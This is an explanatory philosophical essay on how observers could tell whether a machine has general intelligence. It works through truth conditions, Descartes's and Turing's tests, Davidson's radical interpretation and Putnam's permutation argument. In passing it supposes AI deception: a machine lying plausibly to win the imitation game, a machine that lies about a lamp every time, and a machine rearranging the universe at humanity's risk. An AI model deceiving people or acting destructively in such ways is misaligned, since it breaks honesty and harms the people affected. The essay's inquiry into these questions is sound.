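# Recognising an artificial general intelligence by what it says and by what it does

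## What are the two tests, and what would passing one prove?

An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with general intelligence, the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so an observer has to infer whether a machine has it from what the machine prints, speaks or moves. The observer can look at what the machine says about the world and whether it is true, or at what the machine does to the world.

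Both ideas appear in an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It began with a post titled *A Simple Solution to the FAI Problem*, where "FAI" stands for friendly AI, a machine that can be relied on to act for human good. The poster proposed raising such a machine the way parents raise a child, and most of the commenters thought this hopeless. The poster also claimed that people can recognise a machine as intelligent only if they can recognise the truth conditions of what it says, meaning how the world would have to be for its sentences to be true. This claim does not depend on the proposal.

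One commenter answered that the poster should worry about whether the machine is intelligent, and let recognition follow. The commenter added that people might recognise its intelligence by "seeing it successfully rearrange the universe, assuming we survive the process", rather than by checking what it says. The poster replied that ice ages have rearranged the world too.

The first proposal is to judge whether a system is intelligent by the truth of what it says about the world (the test of assertions). The commenter's alternative is to judge it by how it changes its environment (the test of action).

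The commenter changed the poster's idea when restating it. The poster required only that listeners recognise the truth conditions of a machine's sentences, whereas the commenter spoke of evaluating whether what it says is true. "Canberra is in Norway" has clear truth conditions but is false, so a machine that produced only such sentences would pass the poster's test but not the commenter's. The commenter's test is more usable because it yields right and wrong answers that we can count.

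### Propositions, truth conditions and assertions

A proposition is what a sentence says, and it can be true or false. "It is raining" and the German "Es regnet" are different sentences that express the same proposition. The poster held that someone who knows no German can learn the whole meaning of "Schnee ist weiss" by learning that it is true if snow is white.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a sentence's truth conditions in terms of the possible situations in which things are as the sentence represents them. For "it's raining", these are all the possible situations in which it is raining. Beliefs have truth conditions too. *The Useful Idea of Truth* gives the example of a child's belief that her marble is in the basket, which some arrangements of the world would make true and others false.

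A person can know a sentence's truth conditions without knowing whether it is true. Anyone can understand what would make "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" true, but nobody knows whether it is.

To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. An actor who shouts on stage that the castle is burning expresses a proposition without asserting it. Questions and orders are not assertions either. So an observer who applies the test of assertions has to work out what the machine's sentence means, decide whether the machine asserted it, and then check whether it matches the world. A mistake at any of these stages makes the result unreliable.

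The test of action is appealing largely because it avoids the first two stages. An observer can see that a river has been dammed without understanding what anyone said. But the observer can't judge whether the dam is a right or wrong answer without some idea of what it was for.

"Intelligence" is harder to define than any of these. The psychologist R. J. Sternberg remarked that there seem to be almost as many definitions of it as experts asked, a line that *The Futility of Intelligence* takes from a paper by Shane Legg. *Defining intelligence* (1983), a short note in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, calls trying to define it "not very fruitful". The note recommends that researchers identify and analyse separate mechanisms, such as searching through a tree of options, matching patterns, learning from experience, communicating and drawing logical inferences. It adds that every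 program of the day had only a few of these mechanisms.

That is sensible advice for someone building a machine, but it is less help to someone trying to find out what else a finished machine can do. For that purpose, the important part of the definition above is "many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones". A chess program that beats every human player does not meet that definition, however much its chess improves.

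### Criterion or evidence

A criterion is a condition that settles whether something is intelligent, while evidence only makes its intelligence more or less likely. With pregnancy, an embryo in the womb is the criterion, and a line on a test strip is evidence. If the strip is wrong, the definition of pregnancy doesn't have to change.

A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to qualify, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since many four-sided figures are not squares. Failing a necessary condition rules a candidate out, but meeting it doesn't prove that the candidate qualifies. Meeting a sufficient condition does prove it, but failing one leaves the question open. A criterion in the full sense is both necessary and sufficient.

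In the LessWrong exchange, the poster proposed a necessary condition for being recognised as intelligent. To extend this to being intelligent, the poster added that talk of intelligence beyond what people can recognise is empirically meaningless. The commenter denied that the condition was necessary, since there was another way to recognise intelligence. The poster brought up ice ages to argue that this other way was not sufficient.

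The commenter replied that a rearranged universe is "certainly positive evidence for intelligence", and very strong evidence if the new arrangement maximises some simple utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a score), but did not try to defend the claim that rearrangement is sufficient to prove intelligence. This was a good reply, because one ice age refutes the claim that only intelligence rearranges worlds, but not the claim that rearrangement makes intelligence more likely.

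The commenter then asked why the verdict mattered. If people could predict exactly how a machine would rearrange the universe once they switched it on, would their decision to do so depend on whether it was "really" intelligent? The poster conceded that it would not, and said the question mattered only for a project to make an artificial person who is ethical. The poster may have conceded too much, because people can rarely make such a prediction. Someone who cannot foresee what a machine will do in a new situation has good reason to ask whether it can cope with new situations, which is a question about general intelligence.

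### Descartes: words, and range of action

The pairing of words with deeds is much older than the forum. In *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines built to look and behave like human beings, and offered two "very certain" means of telling that they were not human. Both are in the fifth part of the book, and *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* gives the passages in Massey's translation.

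Descartes's first test is whether a machine can arrange its words in enough different ways to respond to the meaning of everything said in its presence, "as even the most stupid human beings can do". He could not conceive of a machine that did this. He did grant that a machine might utter fitting words, for example by asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another.

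The second test is about action. Descartes wrote that such machines might do several things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show they did not act through understanding. He argued that reason is "a universal instrument", useful in every situation, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. He concluded that no machine could have enough arrangements to act in all the situations of life as reason lets people act. He called such a machine "morally impossible", which at the time meant impossible for all practical purposes.

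Descartes applied the same argument to animals. Some animals do certain things more skilfully than people do, but he denied that this showed any mind in them. He argued that if skill at one task were proof of mind, these animals would have more of it than humans and would do better at everything, yet they show no skill in many other tasks. He compared them to a clock, which is made only of wheels and springs but keeps time more accurately than a person can.

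Descartes's two tests differ somewhat from those on the forum. His language test requires apt replies, which may be questions, jokes or excuses as well as true statements. His action test measures breadth, while the commenter's measures the size of the change a machine makes, which can be very large even if the machine only does one thing over and over. Descartes's action test is better for judging whether an intelligence is general, because it gives almost no weight to an excellent result in one area.

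### Turing: words alone

Alan Turing kept only the first test, which judges a machine by what it says. In his 1950 paper, he set aside the question of whether machines can think as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. In the original version of the imitation game, a man and a woman answer a judge's typed questions, and the judge has to say which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether a digital computer could play the man's part satisfactorily against a human opponent. He liked this arrangement because it draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person (quoted in Rapaport, 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*), so a machine does not lose for lacking hands or a face.

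This makes the game a test of words, but hardly a test of whether the machine's statements are true. The machine wins if the judge takes it for a human being, so if it is asked whether it grew up by the sea, a plausible lie helps it more than the truth. Turing also mentioned a variant without the human opponent, known in universities as the *viva voce*, or oral examination. Examiners use it to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", so truth matters much more there.

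Turing did not address what a pass would prove. Rapaport reads him as describing how people come to judge that something is intelligent, not as proposing a test of intelligence. On this reading, Turing expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines without being contradicted. Rapaport similarly holds that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people think a machine has it. That may well be true of the social effects of chatbots, but it does not help an observer who suspects that people are mistaken in thinking a machine is intelligent.

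### How much a pass should change an observer's mind

If a pass is evidence, its strength is a number. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the system is intelligent than if it is not. An observer uses it to update the odds:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × (chance that an intelligent system passes ÷ chance that an unintelligent system passes)

Suppose an observer thinks, before any testing, that 10% of the systems are intelligent. Suppose also that 90% of intelligent systems and 30% of unintelligent ones pass the test. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are intelligent and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 unintelligent systems, 270 pass. So 90 of the 360 systems that pass are intelligent, and a pass raises the probability of intelligence from 10% to 25%. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 30%, or 3.

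If only 3% of unintelligent systems pass instead of 30%, false passes fall from 270 to 27. Intelligent systems then account for 90 of the 117 passes, so the probability that a system that passes is intelligent is about 77%, and the likelihood ratio rises from 3 to 30. Making the test easier for intelligent systems raises the probability much less. If all of them passed and 30% of the others still did, it would rise only from 25% to 27%.

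| Intelligent systems that pass | Unintelligent systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 30 | 77% |

A test that is poor at confirming intelligence can still be quite good at ruling it out. In the first set of figures, 10 intelligent systems and 630 unintelligent ones fail, so a system that fails has about a 1.6% probability of being intelligent. These probabilities also depend on the observer's initial estimate. If the observer starts at 1% instead of 10%, a system that passes even the stricter test has only about a 23% probability of being intelligent.

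At the extremes of this scheme, passing is sufficient for intelligence if no unintelligent system ever passes, and necessary if no intelligent system ever fails. Descartes thought his language test met both conditions, or nearly did, since even the dullest person passes and no machine could. But he had no machines to test, and he assumed there would be no false passes because he could not conceive of a machine that would pass.

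Some false passes come from real machines. Another commenter on *A Simple Solution to the FAI Problem* brought up SHRDLU, an early program that conversed about a small world of toy blocks. When asked how many blocks were not in the box, it answered four. It could also say what the box contained and what was holding up the pyramid. The poster took it for granted that SHRDLU was not an AGI, and nobody in the thread objected. If they were right, at least one system without general intelligence can pass a test that only asks about blocks. SHRDLU would have failed at once if the questions could be about anything, which is why Descartes's insistence on range is useful in practice.

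The person asking the questions also affects the rate. Rapaport uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation, in which an ordinary person chats with a machine, perhaps once, and notices nothing wrong, and aggressive probing, in which an expert looks for whatever the machine lacks. The same machine can pass the first kind of test and fail the second, so Rapaport denies that there is a single Turing Test. He would rather know whether a system has passed many such tests, consistently, before many judges.

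Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests and appear to challenge what Descartes said about words. Millière and Buckner still count performance as "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, which later findings can overturn. A model may solve a set of problems but fail when someone rewords them trivially, in which case it was right for the wrong reasons. A system can also have an ability but fail to show it because something unrelated interfered.

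Measuring a test's rate of false passes requires a collection of systems that everyone agrees are unintelligent. Clocks, ice ages and SHRDLU are a start, but they are very unlike the systems that people argue about. A test may fail every clock and still pass many chatbots, and nobody can count how many of those passes are false without another way of telling which chatbots are intelligent.

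## Must an observer share a world with a machine to understand what it says?

The poster in *A Simple Solution to the FAI Problem* believed that an observer must, and concluded from this that there is only one way to build an AGI. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Understanding a sentence means understanding its truth conditions.
2. A listener can recognise the truth conditions of a speaker's sentences only if both are familiar with the same world.
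3. A listener who cannot recognise any of a speaker's sentences as meaningful cannot recognise it as a speaker, or even as something that thinks.
4. So people can recognise a machine as intelligent only if it shares their familiarity with the world.
5. Programmers cannot write this familiarity into a machine, which can get it only from experience.
6. So anyone who wants an AGI has to build a machine that can think in the way babies can, and then let it experience the world.

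The poster's example was a brain in a vat whose sensations all come from a simulated universe. According to the poster, we could tell that the brain was thinking only if we were familiar with the universe it was thinking about. But we would not have to live there, because the engineers who run the simulation could look up what the brain was seeing at any moment and compare that with its activity. So "sharing a world" with a speaker can only mean having access to the things the speaker talks about.

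### From recognising to creating

The first four steps are about what people can recognise, while the last is about what they can build. One commenter objected that the post turns a modest claim about recognising meaning into an extravagant one about how to produce a friendly machine. A machine might be able to think as soon as someone switches it on, even if nobody can tell until they have watched it for a week, just as people have a blood group before anyone tests their blood.

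The poster's view that intelligence beyond human recognition is meaningless doesn't rule out a machine whose intelligence people can't recognise yet. If they will be able to recognise it next week, it is not beyond human recognition today.

Another commenter disputed the claim that programmers cannot write familiarity with the world into a machine. The commenter argued that this familiarity is some pattern of bits on the machine's drive, and that a programmer can in principle write any pattern of bits, if necessary by copying it from a human brain. The poster replied that people could recognise the bits as thoughts about a shared world only after the machine had spent time in that world. The commenter answered that we would know what the thoughts were about "because of where we got them from".

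A third commenter imagined making seven thousand copies of an AI that had spent a long time in the world. The copies would be indistinguishable from the original, so they would think if it did, even though they were newly made. The poster called this a good argument and fell back on the claim that the only strong evidence of the copies' intelligence would be their resemblance to the educated original. That concedes the main point, because it allows that a machine could think as soon as it was made. Resemblance is also very good evidence in this case, since engineers can compare two copies of a program bit by bit. The poster can still claim that every thinking machine's history includes some experience, but not that each machine must have had that experience itself.

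The remaining dispute was about learning from text. A commenter asked how anyone could know that a program given a million books and a million hours of home videos would never become familiar with the world. The poster agreed that this would count as familiarity but said the trouble would be teaching the machine to read because, unlike a person learning a second language, it would have no language to translate into. Another commenter thought a machine with enough text would soon work out the meaning by looking for patterns.

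Developers have since built language models in much this way, by training programs to predict the next word on enormous amounts of text. These programs answer questions in fluent English, so the commenters were right about how much a machine can get from patterns in text. Whether the programs have learned to read, in the poster's sense, depends on what it takes to mean something by a word.

### How truth conditions can give meanings

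The poster's example, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if snow is white, goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who worked out how to define truth for formal languages such as those of symbolic logic. Tarski required an adequate definition to yield a statement like this one for every sentence of the language:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The words in quotation marks belong to the language under study, and the words after "if and only if" translate them. Philosophers call such a statement a T-sentence. Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth. The American philosopher Donald Davidson instead took truth for granted and used T-sentences to explain meaning, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes.

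Nobody could learn a language as a list of T-sentences, because the list would never end. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, shows with a scrap of French how a few rules can generate them:

- "Marie" refers to Mary, and "Jean" refers to John.
- A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person with that name is sleeping.
- A name, "aime" and another name make a sentence that is true if and only if the first person loves the second.
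- "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.
- Two sentences with "et" between them make a sentence that is true if and only if both are true.

In "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie", the rule for "aime" makes the last three words true if and only if John loves Mary. The rule for "Ce n'est pas le cas que" then makes the whole sentence true if and only if John does not love Mary. The two names and two verbs make only six simple sentences, but a speaker can use "et" and the negation to build any number of longer ones, and the same rules give the truth conditions of them all.

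Explaining meaning through truth faces an obvious objection. Since snow is white and grass is green, it is also correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but the German sentence does not mean that grass is green.

Davidson answered that words appear in more than one sentence. Someone who takes "Schnee" to mean grass will soon meet a German speaker who points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee". T-sentences also have to hold as laws, not merely by coincidence. If snow were black, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, even if grass were still green. So the poster was wrong to say that one truth condition explains the whole meaning of a sentence. The listener also needs to know how its words work in other sentences.

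### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Davidson asked how someone with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of a speaker could find out which T-sentences were correct. He called this radical interpretation. It develops a thought experiment by his mentor, W. V. Quine, in which a linguist visits people whose language she does not know. A rabbit runs past and one of them shouts "Gavagai!" The linguist notes that the speaker accepts this sentence while a rabbit is in view, and checks whether this happens on other occasions. If it does, she tentatively concludes that "Gavagai!" is true when a rabbit is visible to the speaker.

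But the speaker might mean "There's a fox!" and be mistaking rabbits for foxes. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the person believes, and at the start the linguist knows neither. Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson's solution, borrowed from Frank Ramsey's work on decision theory, was to hold one unknown fixed while solving for the other. The linguist assumes that the speaker believes roughly what she would believe in the speaker's position. She sees a rabbit, so she assumes the speaker believes there is a rabbit, and can then work out what "Gavagai!" means.

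This assumption is part of the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must assume a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson later said that "charity" was a misnomer, because the principle has nothing to do with kindness. He thought interpretation was impossible without the principle, because an interpreter who finds no consistent pattern in what a speaker accepts and rejects has nothing to interpret.

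An interpreter can follow the principle and still treat some sentences as false. Suppose the speaker shouts "Gavagai!" at a stuffed rabbit in poor light. It is more reasonable for the linguist to suppose that the speaker made a mistake, one the linguist might also have made, than to make the sentence true by deciding that "gavagai" means "rabbit or stuffed rabbit". A rule that suits such cases is the "principle of humanity", named by the philosopher Richard Grandy in 1973. Under this rule, interpreters attribute to the speaker the beliefs and desires they would have in the speaker's circumstances, and assume that these connect with each other and with reality in some way.

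An interpreter of human beings has good grounds for using Grandy's rule, because the interpreter has eyes, ears and needs much like theirs. The rule is harder to apply to a machine. If a machine's camera has a red filter, an observer who knows about the filter can understand why the machine calls a white wall red. But an observer may have little idea what it would be reasonable to believe after reading a million books and seeing nothing. The rule works best with speakers who resemble us, and part of the dispute about machines is whether they do.

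Correctly matching a speaker's words to the circumstances doesn't settle which part of the circumstances the words are about. When a speaker sees a rabbit and says so, the causes of the remark include the rabbit, the light it reflects and the pattern in the speaker's eyes. Davidson used triangulation to explain why the remark is about the rabbit and not the light. The speaker and the interpreter both respond to something, and each responds to the other's response. The light reaches them along different paths and forms different patterns in their eyes, but the rabbit is a cause they share. As Ellis describes it, this process determines which of its many causes a belief is about. Davidson concluded that only creatures that communicate can have thoughts.

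### Learning what "gorblax" means

A listener can start interpreting a word without being certain what it means. In the LessWrong thread, a commenter supposed that "gorblax" had a 50% chance of meaning "robin". If someone then says "look, a gorblax", the remark is partly meaningful to the listener. The poster asked how the listener could arrive at that 50% without already grasping truth conditions. The percentage is indeed an estimate of a truth condition, but the listener can begin with a guess and improve it by watching.

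Suppose a robin is present in 90% of the speaker's uses of "gorblax" if the word means "robin", and in 20% if it means something else. A robin's presence during any one use is then 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 times as probable if the word means "robin". The listener started with even odds, so one such use raises them to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%. A second raises them to 20.25 to 1, or about 95%, and a third to about 91 to 1, or 99%. This assumes that the three occasions are independent, which they may not be if they all involve the same robin on the same branch.

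A use of the word with no robin present is evidence against the meaning "robin". Such a use has a 10% chance if the word means "robin" and an 80% chance if it doesn't, so it divides the odds of that meaning by eight. One such use after the three successes would lower the probability from 99% to about 92%.

The 90% figure depends on the speaker recognising robins and mostly telling the truth about them. Suppose instead that the speaker uses the word so carelessly that, even if it means "robin", a robin is present in only 20% of its uses. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the listener will learn nothing from any number of uses. This is the principle of charity in numerical form, since observations reveal what a word means only if what the speaker says is dependably connected to what is there.

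Three uses are also weaker evidence than the 99% suggests, because the 20% lumps all the other meanings together. If "gorblax" might mean "bird", and most of the birds in the garden are robins, then a robin will often be present when the word is used to mean "bird" too. Suppose one is present in 60% of such uses. If the listener starts from even odds between "robin" and "bird", three uses with a robin present raise the odds of "robin" to only 3.4 to 1, or about 77%. The listener would learn more by waiting to see whether the speaker says "gorblax" when there is a sparrow and no robin.

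### What the imitation game hides

An interrogator in Turing's imitation game cannot see the other player and exchanges only typed words with it. The interrogator therefore cannot connect those words to things they can both observe. Davidson argued in "Turing's Test" (1990, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004) that this is a serious flaw, though he sympathised with Turing's wish to keep a machine's appearance from affecting the judgement. He wrote that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what a person can be made of, but not about whether his friend was a person.

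Davidson began by simplifying the game: he removed the human rival and asked the interrogator only to decide whether the object was thinking. Comparing the machine with a person measures how well it mimics one, and an object might think even though anyone could tell it from a person.

Suppose that the object types grammatical English, and that its answers fit the questions and show an apparent knowledge of the world. Davidson agreed that this could not be an accident and that thought must be responsible, but the thought might be the programmer's. A programmer who understands English could have settled how words connect with things, then given the object only connections between words. In that case the sentences on the screen have meanings but the object doesn't mean anything by them, though the interrogator would see the same sentences if it did.

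Davidson argued that we have two ways to understand what a human being says. We can usually assume that people learned their words in the normal way, from contact with the things the words stand for. Or we can watch how someone's words vary with what is happening nearby. The imitation game rules out both, since the interrogator doesn't know what sort of object is replying and cannot see what it responds to. Davidson complained that the game "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", whereas some critics had accused Turing of relying too much on outward behaviour.

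He therefore proposed bringing the object into the open, where there can be a "three-way interaction among object, interrogator, and a shared world". The object's body then matters, because the object has to respond to many of the same things as the interrogator. It can do so through different organs, just as blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people.

The early program SHRDLU partly met this demand within its small world of blocks. The LessWrong poster remarked that when SHRDLU talked about the blocks, it was obviously referring to a shared world. But nobody in that thread took it for an AGI, so a shared world may help an observer understand a machine without showing that its intelligence is general.

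Davidson did not think present contact was enough either. He argued that meaning something by a word requires the right kind of history. A computer with sensors might print "That's a dog" whenever a dog was in range, only because someone had programmed it to. Davidson compared it to a person who has never met a dog but has often met "cogs", different animals that look exactly like dogs, and calls them "dogs". If this person sees a real dog and says "That's a dog", the remark is a mistake, because the word as this person uses it applies to cogs. Davidson took this argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

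The next essay in the book extends this to a case in which lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical double of Davidson. The double seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson denied that it would have thoughts, because it has never encountered his friends or anything else, and he held that a thought about stars or squid must trace back causally to examples of them.

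The seven thousand copies are a difficult case for this view. Their use of "dog" traces back to real dogs through the machine that the engineers copied. But Davidson also wrote that an artefact must have learned from causal interactions with the world, and a new copy has not done this itself. Language models raise the same difficulty. Their use of "dog" traces back to dogs through millions of people who met dogs and wrote about them. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, applies Davidson's criticism to sophisticated language models and concludes that they do not overcome it.

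That conclusion is open to question, because Davidson admitted that it was unclear exactly what kind of history different thoughts require. One of his own examples suggests that indirect contact is sometimes enough. He pointed out that people born long after the Civil War cannot remember it, however much they have heard about it. But they can think and say true things about it, even though they know it only from other people's words. Davidson could reply that these people have met soldiers, guns and death in some form, so their other words have a direct connection to the world. A model that learned only from text has no such words. Many newer systems also process images and sound, and for them the question is how much contact is enough.

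### Could a brain in a vat be intelligent?

Davidson claimed that an interrogator who cannot see what a machine's words connect with cannot tell what it means. He made the separate claim that a machine without the right connections and history does not think at all. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees that apt replies don't by themselves make a machine a thinker, but rejects Davidson's reason, which is that thinking depends on such connections.

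Kuczynski imagines a double of an ordinary man, John, formed by chance in a sandstorm. When John says "Plato was wise", he refers to Plato, because a chain of causes connects his use of the name to Plato. The double makes the same sounds but has no such connection, so it refers to no one. Kuczynski accepts this, but he holds that a creature may be able to think even if it cannot think about Plato.

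Kuczynski's main example is a brain in a vat. Such a brain cannot think about Socrates or water, but it can dream, and dreaming is a kind of thinking. People who dream about unicorns are thinking, even though unicorns don't exist. Kuczynski argues that the brain would also keep many ordinary concepts. To have the concept of a leg, you need to know what legs do, but he sees no reason why you must have come into contact with one. He also argues that growing up among real objects would not by itself make you a better mathematician than a twin of your brain in a vat.

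A defender of Davidson could insist that grasping any proposition requires some causal contact with the world, so a brain in a vat grasps none. Kuczynski replies that Einstein's brain in a vat would still not be stupid, or in the same category as a rock or a cactus. If it grasps no propositions, he argues, then intelligence must be something other than the ability to see how propositions bear on one another.

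The example of Einstein's brain is persuasive, but partly because we already know what that brain can do. It suggests that something can be intelligent without referring to its surroundings. It gives no reason to think that an unfamiliar computer is intelligent, and Kuczynski leaves that question open.

An observer would also have the practical problem of telling that the brain in a vat is intelligent. Mathematics might help, because the observer and the brain could both understand it without having encountered any of the same objects. If wires from the vat carried bursts of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 pulses, an observer could recognise the prime numbers. This would be weak evidence of general intelligence, since a very simple program can print prime numbers. Still, the example suggests that communication can begin with less of a shared world than the LessWrong poster thought.

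Davidson would not have accepted that a mind might be permanently closed to interpreters. He wrote that an artefact "thinks only if its thinking can be understood by a human interpreter". This claim rests on his view that the evidence available to a radical interpreter settles every fact about what a speaker means. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, reports that Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig could not reconstruct a persuasive argument for this view. Gross defends Davidson against one of their objections, but suggests that psycholinguistics and neuroscience may supply evidence about meaning that no radical interpreter could observe. Ellis likewise finds no support in Davidson's writings for the view of the mind from which his philosophy starts, but does not claim that the view is false.

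Without that view, a failure to interpret a machine doesn't prove that it has no thoughts. The interpreter may only have lacked the right evidence, some of which might be inside the machine. Davidson's claim about the interrogator is much safer: an observer who cannot connect a machine's words with anything cannot check whether what it says is true.

### When the observer supplies the truth

The principle of charity creates a problem for the test of assertions. Suppose an observer interprets a machine's first 100 sentences by choosing the meanings that make most of them true, and 95 come out true. This doesn't show that the machine is right 95% of the time, because if it had printed other sentences, the observer would have chosen other meanings, and the score might have been just as high. Ellis notes that agreement between speaker and interpreter is both a requirement of interpretation and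 a result of it. That may not trouble someone who only wants to understand a speaker, but it makes the method unsuitable for testing one.

Suppose a machine watches a lamp and prints "zop" when the lamp is on and "mip" when it is off. A charitable observer decides that "zop" means "on" and "mip" means "off", and so counts every report as true. A second machine prints the two words the other way round. The observer swaps the meanings and again counts every report as true. But the second machine's builder may have meant it to use the first machine's language and lie every time. The observer cannot distinguish a perfect liar from a truthful speaker of another language by comparing the words with the lamp, and has learned only that the words vary with the lamp.

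Charitable interpretation can't make every set of answers true. Suppose a machine uses ten words, each with two possible meanings, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible dictionaries. Suppose also that the machine answers yes-or-no questions at random. Under any one dictionary, the chance that ten answers are all true is 1 in 1,024. So on average one of the dictionaries will make all ten true, and an observer who searches for it may well find it. With twenty answers, the chance for each dictionary falls to about one in a million, and the chance that any of the 1,024 will work is at most about 0.1%.

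The risk of circularity therefore depends on how much freedom the observer has and how much the machine has said. If the observer can give a word a new meaning in every sentence, a perfect score is worthless. But if the same ten words must keep their meanings through hundreds of sentences, finding a dictionary that makes nearly all the sentences true shows that the machine's words are not random. It does not prove that the machine is intelligent, since the lamp-watcher would also pass.

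Human judges often demand less consistency than Davidson's principle requires. Akoğlan describes PC Therapist, a program that competed in 1991 in the first Loebner Prize contest, a public version of Turing's game. It gave whimsical replies instead of keeping up a coherent conversation, and five of the ten judges took it for a human. They seem to have treated its incoherence as a playful personality. An interpreter who demanded consistency would have had much more trouble finding anything the program meant.

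### True sentences about the wrong objects

A dictionary may get every sentence right and still not settle what the individual words refer to. Putnam showed this with his permutation argument, by systematically exchanging objects. Suppose a world contains only a cup, a ball and a key, and only the cup and the key are red. The objects are arranged in a circle, with the ball after the cup, the key after the ball, and the cup after the key.

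| Word | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" | the cup | the ball |
| "ball" | the ball | the key |
| "key" | the key | the cup |
| "is red" | is red | comes just after a red thing |

On the ordinary interpretation, "The cup is red" is true because the cup is red. On the shifted interpretation, the same sentence means that the ball comes just after a red thing, which is also true, because the ball comes just after the cup. "The ball is red" is false on the ordinary interpretation. On the shifted one, it means that the key comes just after a red thing, which is also false, because the key comes just after the ball, which is not red. "The key is red" is true on both interpretations.

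The two interpretations would still agree if the colours changed. If someone painted the cup blue, "The cup is red" would become false on both. The method also works for larger worlds and for words such as "heavier than", as long as the interpreter shifts every name and description to match. So an observer who knows exactly when each of a machine's sentences is true still cannot deduce from this alone that "cup" refers to cups.

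A natural reply is that cups, not balls, cause people to say "cup". Putnam answered that an interpreter can reinterpret the word "cause" along with all the others. His critics objected that causation itself connects "cup" to cups, however anyone interprets the word "cause". The critics have the stronger argument, because a real connection does not depend on how people describe it. But an observer then needs evidence of that connection as well as a list of true sentences, which is another reason to let the observer see the machine, as Davidson wanted.

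The argument weakens the test of assertions less than one might expect, because the same sentences are true under both interpretations and the machine gets the same score whichever the observer adopts. Davidson compared rival interpretations that fit a speaker equally well to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison is reassuring only if the same sentences are true under each interpretation. Otherwise, the machine's score depends on which one the observer adopts.

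### Fixing the meanings first

An observer can avoid much of the circularity by using some of a machine's utterances to settle what its words mean, and others to check whether it is right. With "gorblax", the observer decides from a few early sightings that the word means "robin", writes this down and does not change it. The machine then watches a garden through a camera for a month and reports a gorblax 50 times. If the recordings show a robin for 46 of these reports, 92% of them were true. The observer's choice of meaning did not guarantee this, because all 50 reports could have been false.

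The rules of a language make this method far more powerful. Someone who has worked out "Marie", "Jean", "aime" and the negation from a few simple sentences can check sentences that the speaker has never produced. The rules already determine when those sentences are true, so the observer cannot choose what they mean.

The observer must not change the dictionary every time a sentence comes out false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an interpreter can vary the reading of one sentence by making compensating changes elsewhere, and a determined defender of the machine could keep doing so. But an observer who never changes the dictionary may blame the machine for the observer's own mistake. For example, if "gorblax" means "bird", the machine is right to use it for a sparrow, even if the observer's dictionary translates the word differently.

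The pattern of errors can help an observer tell whether the dictionary or the machine is wrong. If all four false reports were about sparrows, the fault is probably in the dictionary, but if they were about a cat, a watering can and two empty lawns, the machine is probably wrong. An observer who corrects the dictionary then needs to test it on new utterances.

This method still assumes that the machine was mostly truthful while the observer was settling the meanings, so the observer would not detect a machine that always lied about the lamp. But a machine that is reliable about robins and unreliable about rivers will score differently on the two, as long as the observer has settled what its words for both mean.

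When a machine uses a language that people already share, the observer doesn't have to work out what the words mean. English speakers had fixed the meanings of "Canberra" and "Norway" before any chatbot existed, so "Canberra is in Norway" is false no matter what produced it. Davidson would have asked what entitles the observer to assume that the machine is speaking English. He once claimed that understanding another person's speech always involves radical interpretation, even between speakers of the same language, though Ellis reports that Davidson later abandoned this claim.

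Davidson's own account of the imitation game allows a simpler answer. He said that the interrogator is right to take the machine's words as meaningful, even if the machine doesn't mean anything by them. An observer can therefore judge whether English sentences are true or false before deciding whether a chatbot asserts them. His example was a computer that lists Alitalia Flight 19 as leaving Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. He denied that the computer knew this, since it did not know what a flight was or where Turin was. But a traveller could learn the time from it, and could find out at the airport if it was wrong.

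## Does a chatbot assert anything?

Chatbots raise the puzzle of Davidson's timetable computer on a larger scale. When a chatbot prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", an observer can ask whether the sentence means anything, whether the chatbot is asserting it, and whether the chatbot believes it.

People can say meaningful things without asserting them, as actors do when they speak their lines, and they can assert things they don't believe, as a press officer may. So an argument that a chatbot's sentences are meaningful doesn't show that it asserts them.

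### Do the sentences mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that chatbots do not assert anything. On their view, an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and a language model has none.

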